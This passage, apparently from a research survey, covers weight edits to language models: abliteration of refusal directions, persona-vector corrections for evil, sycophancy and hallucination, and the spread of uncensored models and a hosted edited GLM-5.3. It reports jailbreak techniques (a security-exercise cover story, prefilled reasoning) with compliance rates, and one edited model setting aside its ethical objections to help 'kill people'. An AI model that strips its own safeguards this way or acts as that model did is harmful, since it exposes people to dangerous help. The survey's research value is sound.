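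Chen and colleagues ran an automated search of 201 trials, varying the layer that supplied the direction, the parts of the model to edit and the strength of the edit. They scored each trial on how often the edited model still misbehaved and on its KL divergence from the original model. They measured the divergence over several tokens and a broad range of prompts, which is stricter than the usual practice of measuring it on only the first token of harmless answers.

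At the same rate of misbehaviour, their edits had 51 to 80 per cent lower divergence than plain abliteration. Some of that gain may not come from the new column, because the researchers had searched for plain edits that minimised the old single-token measure. They recalculated those results on the new measure but did not search again for plain edits that minimised it.

### Results before and after further training

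The researchers selected a few of the edited models and gave them one round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The preferred answers followed the constitution. The researchers named the resulting models Snowdon.

Both Snowdon models scored about 75 points higher than the originals, on a 100-point scale, in a test of contested geopolitical topics judged by five language models. Their average scores across 18 benchmarks of general ability stayed within a point of the originals'. These results measure the combined effect of the edit and the preference training. According to the model card, the edit causes most of the change in behaviour, and the training corrects what the edit misses.

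The larger model showed more damage on other tests. The last column shows Thomson, which the company made by training Snowdon much further.

| Test (per cent) | Original Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon, edited and trained with DPO | Thomson, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Average over all benchmarks | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Factuality of legal research reports | 85 | 71 | 83 |
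| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 54.1 | 49.9 | 54.4 |
| Safety suite of 11,167 cases | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Its cases on reliable information | 94.7 | 65.2 | 89.8 |

The overall average did not show these losses, which were heavy in factual reliability. The edit is a plausible cause, since abliterated models have often become less truthful too, but the preference training could also be responsible. The smaller Snowdon lost only 1.5 points on the adversarial safety tests, so heavy damage was not inevitable. The safety suite was graded by a single language model that had not been calibrated against human judgement, and some of the failures may reflect how it scores answers. Snowdon's pass rate on the suite's political questions fell from 97.8 to 72.4 per cent, possibly because a cautious grader finds more to fault in answers that engage with contested subjects.

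The training that turned Snowdon into Thomson was far more extensive than the runs in which Glass and colleagues saw refusal return. It began with 200 billion tokens of text, with all weights trainable, and continued with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Afterwards, political neutrality was higher than at any earlier stage, so there is no sign that the old evasions came back.

This is still weak evidence that the edit lasted. The reinforcement learning included rewards based on the constitution, so the later training supported the edit instead of opposing it. Chen and colleagues also merged the model partway through, by averaging its new weights with those from before the 200 billion tokens. If training changes an edited matrix W′ by U, and the merge keeps a fraction m of the new weights, the result is

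(1 − m)W′ + m(W′ + U) = W′ + mU.

Any component along v that training had restored therefore shrank by the factor m. To find out whether the edit still contributed to Thomson's behaviour, someone would have to give an unedited Qwen the same training and compare the two models. To check whether the edit persisted in the weights, they would have to measure how strongly Thomson's weights write along v.

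### Keeping the refusals that developers want

Removing political evasions can also remove refusals of dangerous requests, since a model declines in both cases. According to the model card, plain ablation cut the smaller Qwen's refusals of unsafe requests from 98.5 to 73.2 per cent, while Snowdon still refused 97.8 per cent. Snowdon also had preference training, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from its more careful edit. The card describes the two models as equally re-aligned, but Chen and colleagues report that plain ablation never reached Snowdon's level.

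Researchers had already tried to separate unwanted refusals from wanted ones in 2024. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), looked for a direction behind these false refusals and removed from it whatever it shared with the direction for true refusals. If f is the false-refusal vector and r̂ the true refusal direction, the vector they ablated was

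f′ = f − λr̂(r̂ᵀf).

With λ = 1, f′ is perpendicular to r̂, so ablating f′ does not immediately change the signal for true refusals. With a smaller λ, the projection removes only that fraction of the overlap, so ablating f′ also weakens some true refusals. A developer can use λ to adjust how a model treats borderline requests. The researchers reported that the method reduced false refusals while largely preserving safety and general ability. Wollschläger and colleagues later found that ablating one direction can weaken a perpendicular one, so even λ = 1 does not guarantee that true refusals stay intact.

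### Corrections that strengthen or weaken a trait

The training-free task vectors of Perin and colleagues start from a different kind of direction, the persona vector, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as evil or sycophancy. To find one, researchers have a model answer questions under a prompt that brings out the trait and under another that suppresses it. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show or suppress the trait as intended. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of remaining answers.

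A persona vector specifies a change to the residual stream, but not the weight change that would produce it. An ordinary task vector is a weight change, calculated by subtracting the original model's weights from a fine-tuned model's, so it requires fine-tuning first. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a version that needs two small fine-tuning runs, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and uses the difference between the resulting weights to reduce sycophancy.

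Perin and colleagues avoid fine-tuning by calculating a change directly from the persona vector, the existing weights and the average input. We can split any weight matrix into separate channels, W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each channel measures the input along vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ and writes it along uᵢ. The correction measures the same input directions but writes everything along the trait's direction, ŝ:

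ΔW = ŝ(Σ ±σᵢvᵢ)ᵀ.

Each plus or minus sign matches the sign of the average input's component along vᵢ. Every channel then contributes a positive amount on the average input, so the total push is towards the trait. The edited matrix is W + αΔW, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Since ΔW has the same overall size as W, α also gives the relative size of the edit.

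The correction works differently from a projection, which removes only what a layer would have written. Suppose a matrix has two channels, with strengths 3 and 1, that read the first and second entries of its input, and the average input is (2, −1). The row in the correction is then (3, −1). It produces a push of 6 + 1 = 7 towards the trait on the average input, and a push of 7 away from it on the input (−2, 1). A negative α reverses both pushes, so an edit that suppresses a trait on typical inputs could strengthen it on unusual ones.

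Perin and colleagues tested both adding and subtracting a correction on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked ordinary questions when adding it, but when subtracting it they used prompts that told the model to display the trait. The table gives trait scores from 0 to 100, assigned by another language model.

| Model and trait | Ordinary questions, original | Ordinary questions, correction added | Trait-eliciting prompts, original | Trait-eliciting prompts, correction subtracted |
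|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.0 | 63.3 | 95.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.0 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.6 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.0 | 62.0 | 69.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.5 | 99.8 | 79.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.4 | 89.8 | 64.7 | 3.1 |

Each edit's strength was chosen by how well adding the edit increased the trait, and the sign was then reversed to reduce the trait. Steering away from the trait at run time reduced it much less than the edits did, leaving Llama's scores at 58.7 for evil, 79.1 for hallucination and 53.7 for sycophancy.

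The edits mostly preserved general ability, although subtracting the hallucination correction lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 5.9 points. Adding all three corrections together and subtracting the sum brought Llama's score below 2 on every trait without hurting its arithmetic, but lowered Qwen's GSM8K score from 78.5 to 69.6. The traits overlapped in Qwen as they had in Llama, and the hallucination correction suppressed evil slightly better than the evil correction did.

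Because the correction depends on the average input, Perin and colleagues also tested the Llama edits on benchmarks they had not used to construct them. The results were less impressive than the near-zero scores. Subtracting the sycophancy correction lowered sycophancy from 95.3 to 92.1 per cent on questions about language research and from 83.5 to 75.3 per cent on political ones. Subtracting the evil correction raised accuracy on moral judgements from 50.1 to 55.5 per cent. All the changes from subtraction were in the intended direction, but the model still agreed with the user 92 per cent of the time on the language research questions, so it had not lost the disposition to flatter.

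The edit largely stopped the models from acting out a trait when instructed to, but did much less to reduce a tendency already present in their ordinary answers. A developer would need to remove that kind of existing tendency from a misaligned model. Perin and colleagues also did not train their edited models further, so the results show that the edit needs no run-time intervention, but not whether it would survive more training.

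### Directions that last through training

Nadaf found that three weight edits left emergent misalignment in place, and that the structure behind it was present before the harmful training began. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, investigated how early such structure forms. They extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, saved while it was first learning to predict text. The model could not yet follow a system prompt at these checkpoints, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description.

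Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end. The early vectors still increased the corresponding traits when the researchers added them to the finished chat model. Later training, mainly preference optimisation, had made evil and sycophancy harder to bring out but had not removed the directions. Results were similar for a second model, Apertus 8B, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

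Other work also finds directions that remain useful after more training. In *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering*, an honesty direction kept working after the model it came from was fine-tuned further. Steering along it raised the honesty rate from 46.2 to 79.4 per cent in models that had become dishonest through emergent misalignment. *HeadEdit* (2026) corrects behaviour at the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. The same correction could be reused after DPO without retuning.

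If a direction is stable, a developer could find it once, delete it, and expect the deletion to keep working as training continued. But a direction that still works for steering may be a poor one to delete. The earliest persona vectors in OLMo-3 had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Adding one unit of such an early vector still moves the model about 0.3 units along the later direction, and adding more of it can make up the difference.

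Steering can be made stronger to compensate for an inaccurate direction, but deletion cannot. If a signal lies entirely along the later direction, deleting a direction with cosine c to it removes only a fraction c² of the signal's component along the later direction. At a cosine of 0.3, 91 per cent remains, and even at 0.95, about 10 per cent remains. Most of the direction's movement in OLMo-3 came early in pretraining, so a direction from a late checkpoint would be a much safer choice, but successful steering alone does not show that it is accurate enough to delete.

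The same stability is a problem if the aim is to remove the trait permanently. A direction that forms early and survives later training probably helps the model predict text, since text is full of cruel and flattering characters. Training can suppress a trait without removing the model's representation of it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) reports a possible example in political opinion. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the conservative think tank's own voice, while the chat version described it from the outside.

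Tam scored the raw and chat models on 84 prompts, along a direction that separated tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Scores ranged over 1.75 units in the raw model and only 0.40 in the chat model. Tam found the direction in the chat model, however, so the raw model's scores may not measure partisanship in the same way. Strengthening the signal along that direction could make the chat model write partisan text, although sometimes for the wrong party. This is firmer evidence than the scores that the chat model could still take sides, despite its neutral answers.

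A weight edit would go further than this training by stopping the layers from writing along the direction. But as with refusal, it would leave in place the weights that respond to the direction, and later training could use them again. Persona directions form early in pretraining and persist, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest intervening while the directions are forming.

A developer who edits a finished model could at least monitor the stable direction, checking after each round of training whether activity along it had returned. This would detect the trait only if it came back along the same direction, and refusal appears to have come back in some other way in Glass and colleagues' models.

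## Edited models in circulation and the two uses of the technique

Refusal edits have spread much further than the trait edits described so far, most of which have had few users outside the groups that made them. Within two months of the April 2024 preview, hobbyists were publishing their own edited models, and by September 2026 there were thousands of such models.

### How the name and the models spread

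The name "abliteration" seems to have come from a developer called FailSpy, who adapted the researchers' code into a program named "abliterator" and published a collection of edited models. The word looks like a blend of "ablate" and "obliterate". In June 2024, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* brought the technique to a wider audience and included a simplified version of FailSpy's code.

Many of the edited models are on Hugging Face, a website where people share open-weight models. Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, counted 8,159 models there labelled "abliterated" on 23 September 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 in July with the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of an editing program). The two counts used different search terms, so they can't be compared to get a growth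 rate.

Both totals probably include many copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tried to separate copies from originals by using a language model to sort 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages where people publish models and datasets. The paper found that 12,360 were connected with removing safeguards by any method, but only 3,471 of these held original uncensored models. The others included compressed copies and merges of several models. The paper also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. Some used one by default, so a person could be running an edited model without having chosen it.

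Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. Some users are already preparing for further removals. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, describes a members-only archive that shares models over BitTorrent, which sends files directly between users' computers. On 30 November its catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them abliterated models. The models' original pages were all still online the next day. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model with only one copy in the archive.

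### A company that sells access to an edited model

On 31 August 2026, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched an edited version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Wright 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Gizmodo). According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk 2026), Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety work. The edited version therefore went on sale within days of the weights' release.

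The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists intended uses including red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), trust and safety work, synthetic training data, machine-learning research, and defence and government work. A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models would not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

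Customers can set further limits with a filter that checks each request against rules they choose, then allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates it. In one example on the home page, the filter blocks a request for help with harassing a colleague. The company has in effect moved refusal from the weights into separate software. The filter works only while someone runs it in front of the model, so it would not restrict a downloaded copy. Abliteration doesn't offer downloads, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). It runs the model itself and charges for access.

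The company also claims that its edit leaves the rest of GLM-5.3 unchanged, including its reasoning and coding. Those abilities may well be intact, but earlier edits had their most consistent side effects elsewhere. Other abliterated models kept most of their benchmark scores but became more optimistic or less truthful.

Some of the demand for such a service is legitimate. When Anthropic, a US AI company, released its Fable 5 model in June, customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to an open model during an attack because a commercial one had refused to help. This case supports reducing refusals in defensive work, though not necessarily removing all of them.

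Critics of the launch worried more about the sale than the method. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a "grey market" in jailbroken versions of mainstream models. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. McGuire was also alarmed that US technology was helping people develop and run these models.

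Selling access makes an edited model available to more people than the free files do. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so few people could run an edited copy themselves, whereas a customer of the hosted service needs only an account. But a hosted service is also much easier to control than copies on private machines, because the company can keep records of requests and block customers, and a regulator could order it to stop.

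No federal policy at the time required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August the Trump administration had introduced a framework under which the largest US developers would voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check before release. The framework exempted open models, but including them might not have made much difference in this case, because the check examines the developer's version and the editing happens after release. A useful check for an open model would have to measure what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

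The launch came during a wider argument about open models, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*. In July there were reports that the administration was considering a ban on domestic use of Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, replied in an open letter that open weights make effective safeguards easier to build, because a broad community can examine them. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

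### Whether publishing the method added much risk

Arditi and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper that people could already remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, so the new method made this only marginally easier and did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. They estimated that their method could jailbreak a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They also warned that the risk of misuse, which they considered relatively low at the time, could soon become significant as models improved.

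We can't tell from the number of abliterated models whether they were right, because many of the people who made these models might otherwise have fine-tuned them. If the September counts are roughly comparable, models labelled "abliterated" could make up as much as two-thirds of the repositories connected with removing safeguards. That would make the edit the usual method, but it wouldn't show that the edit had created the demand. Also, once one person has edited a model, everyone else can download it, and they gain nothing from that person having spent $5 on an edit rather than a larger sum on fine-tuning.

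Tests of GLM-5.3 provide better evidence. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report getting around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the technique. Vonk gives the results for each technique, from 50 runs per variant.

| Technique | Change to the weights | GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
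| Telling the model that it is taking part in a security exercise | None | 64% |
| Writing the start of its reasoning, as if it had already decided to comply | None | 92% |
| Abliteration | Refusal edited out | 100% |

Abliteration was the most effective method, but writing the start of the model's reasoning was only about four runs in 50 behind. The model's refusals would have been weak even if nobody had discovered a refusal direction, which supports the 2024 argument. The comparison didn't include fine-tuning, which was the alternative Arditi and colleagues had in mind.

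Wright reports that on three public benchmarks the original GLM-5.3 scored about 90 per cent for refusing dangerous requests, while Anthropic's edited version scored 3, 2 and 12 per cent. In one example, the edited model was asked to help "kill people". It went through ethical objections in its written reasoning, then set them aside and helped. This is only one example, but it fits the earlier evidence that a model can recognise harm after it has lost the tendency to refuse.

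Editing the newest models costs much more than the 2024 estimate of $5. Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. The team estimated that experienced people would need about 600 hours, or $1,200, which is still 240 times the 2024 figure. GLM-5.3's size probably explains some of the difference, but if cost rose in proportion to size, a 240-fold increase would imply a model of about 17 trillion parameters. Much of the time may have gone into trying and testing different edits, as in Young's 100-trial searches. A company or criminal group could still easily afford a few thousand dollars, and only one has to pay if it shares the edited model.

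A larger change is in what an edited model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to build a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided was too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models on cyber tasks, but called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

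Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit commercially if people saw open ones as dangerous. But the government's assessment also found strong cyber capabilities. On this evidence, Arditi and colleagues were probably right to say that publishing the method added little to the risk of releasing weights, and to warn that this risk could grow. Publication also helped defenders, because researchers had to know about the edit before they trained models to keep refusing despite it.

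### One operation for good and bad tendencies

The formula W′ = W − ddᵀW removes the direction d from the matrix W in the same way whether or not the behaviour behind d is desirable. Whoever chooses the examples used to compute d makes that judgement. The procedure removes refusal when the examples are harmful and harmless requests, and it might remove some flattery when they are flattering and frank answers. In *heretic*, Vinay-Umrethe offers a single program for both removing "censorship" and reducing sycophancy. FailSpy had already used the technique in 2024 to give a model called MopeyMule a melancholy way of talking.

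The technique is hard to restrict without losing its possible safety uses, because the same software could delete either a refusal direction or a direction for deceit. The two uses differ much more in the examples they need than in the software. Refusals are far easier to collect than deceptive answers, which may be one reason why removing refusal is so far ahead.

### Adding a direction that someone published for removal

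A researcher who publishes a direction so that others can remove a bad trait also lets them add that trait. Adding a persona direction made Nadaf's well-behaved model misaligned, and Perin and colleagues' weight corrections could strengthen a trait as well as weaken it.

An imprecise direction may be more useful for adding a trait than for removing it, because someone can make up for the error by adding more of the direction, while deletion can go no further once the direction is gone. If a published direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the one that carries the trait, adding two units of it moves the model one unit along the trait's direction. It also adds about 1.7 units of unrelated change, which could make the answers less coherent, but whoever adds it can adjust the amount until the result is good enough.

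A direction is specific to one model's residual stream, so it may be useless for a new model. The example prompts and the method of comparing them transfer much better. A laboratory that withheld its direction for deceit but published the prompts used to find it would therefore prevent little misuse.

Even if the developer publishes only the edited model, anyone with its weights can work out which direction a full projection deleted, as with refusal. They could then add that direction back to the activations while the model runs, and perhaps restore the trait. A partial edit would be harder to detect this way.

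### Closed and open models after an edit

Anyone who has the weights can use the technique for either purpose, but normally only the company has a closed model's weights. The cover story that often worked on GLM-5.3 failed on Claude in Anthropic's tests. Outsiders could not try the other two techniques on Claude because Anthropic's service doesn't let users write the start of the model's reasoning, and abliteration requires the weights.

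A company that finds and deletes a direction for deceit in a closed model controls all later training, so it can repeat its tests after each round and withdraw the model if the deceit returns. It still has to worry about prompts it never tested and about theft of the weights, especially the version from before the edit. Outsiders have to trust the company, because they cannot check whether the edit removed anything else or whether the company has used the same method to strengthen a trait that suits it. Vonk makes a similar point about refusal, that keeping weights private prevents misuse but leaves users dependent on the company.

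If the company instead releases the edited weights, everyone who downloads them starts with a model without the direction. Independent researchers can look for side effects, as Fafuła did with abliterated models. But the company can't recall the copies, make anyone test for deceit after fine-tuning, or stop people from adding the direction again. Z.ai's experience with refusal is a warning, since people were publishing edited versions of GLM-5.3 within days.

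Fewer people might edit a model to restore deceit than to remove refusal. People remove refusal because it gets in their way, and few would want a model that deceives them. Someone might still restore deceit deliberately to pass a deceptive model on to others, and people who fine-tune the model for an unrelated purpose could bring the deceit back by accident.

### What the number of copies shows about persistence

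Thousands of abliterated models are in circulation, and the oldest date from 2024. They show that the edit survives copying. The files in all 33 entries in the *LibreAGI* catalogue matched the originals on Hugging Face in size and cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Different files almost never have the same hash, so the copies contain exactly the same weights, including the edited ones. Exact copies of one edited model therefore count as only one test of the edit.

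Compressed copies differ slightly because compression usually rounds the weights. In the worked example of the 2024 edit, the direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the projection turned the column (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). Rounding each entry to the nearest quarter gives (0.75, −0.5), which has a component of 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 along the direction. The original column had a component of 2, so this rather coarse rounding restores only 2.5 per cent of it.

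Merging can undo more. If someone averages an edited matrix W′ with the unedited W in equal parts, the result writes along d half as strongly as the original did, because

dᵀ(½W′ + ½W) = ½dᵀW.

The merged model might still have "abliterated" in its name.

The number of copies is very little evidence of whether edited models still refuse less after further training. In the runs by Glass and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning brought back much of the refusal in all five models while barely changing the edit. To learn whether the same happens to models on Hugging Face, someone would have to identify edited models that other people later fine-tuned, find out what was in the training data, and measure refusals before and after the fine-tuning.

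Published models are also a biased sample. If a model began refusing again after fine-tuning, its publisher would probably edit it again or not release it as uncensored. The labels are not always reliable either, as Abliterlitics found with one of the Gemma variants. The 3,471 original models in the September survey could still provide useful evidence if someone traced which of them people had trained further and tested those models before and after that training.
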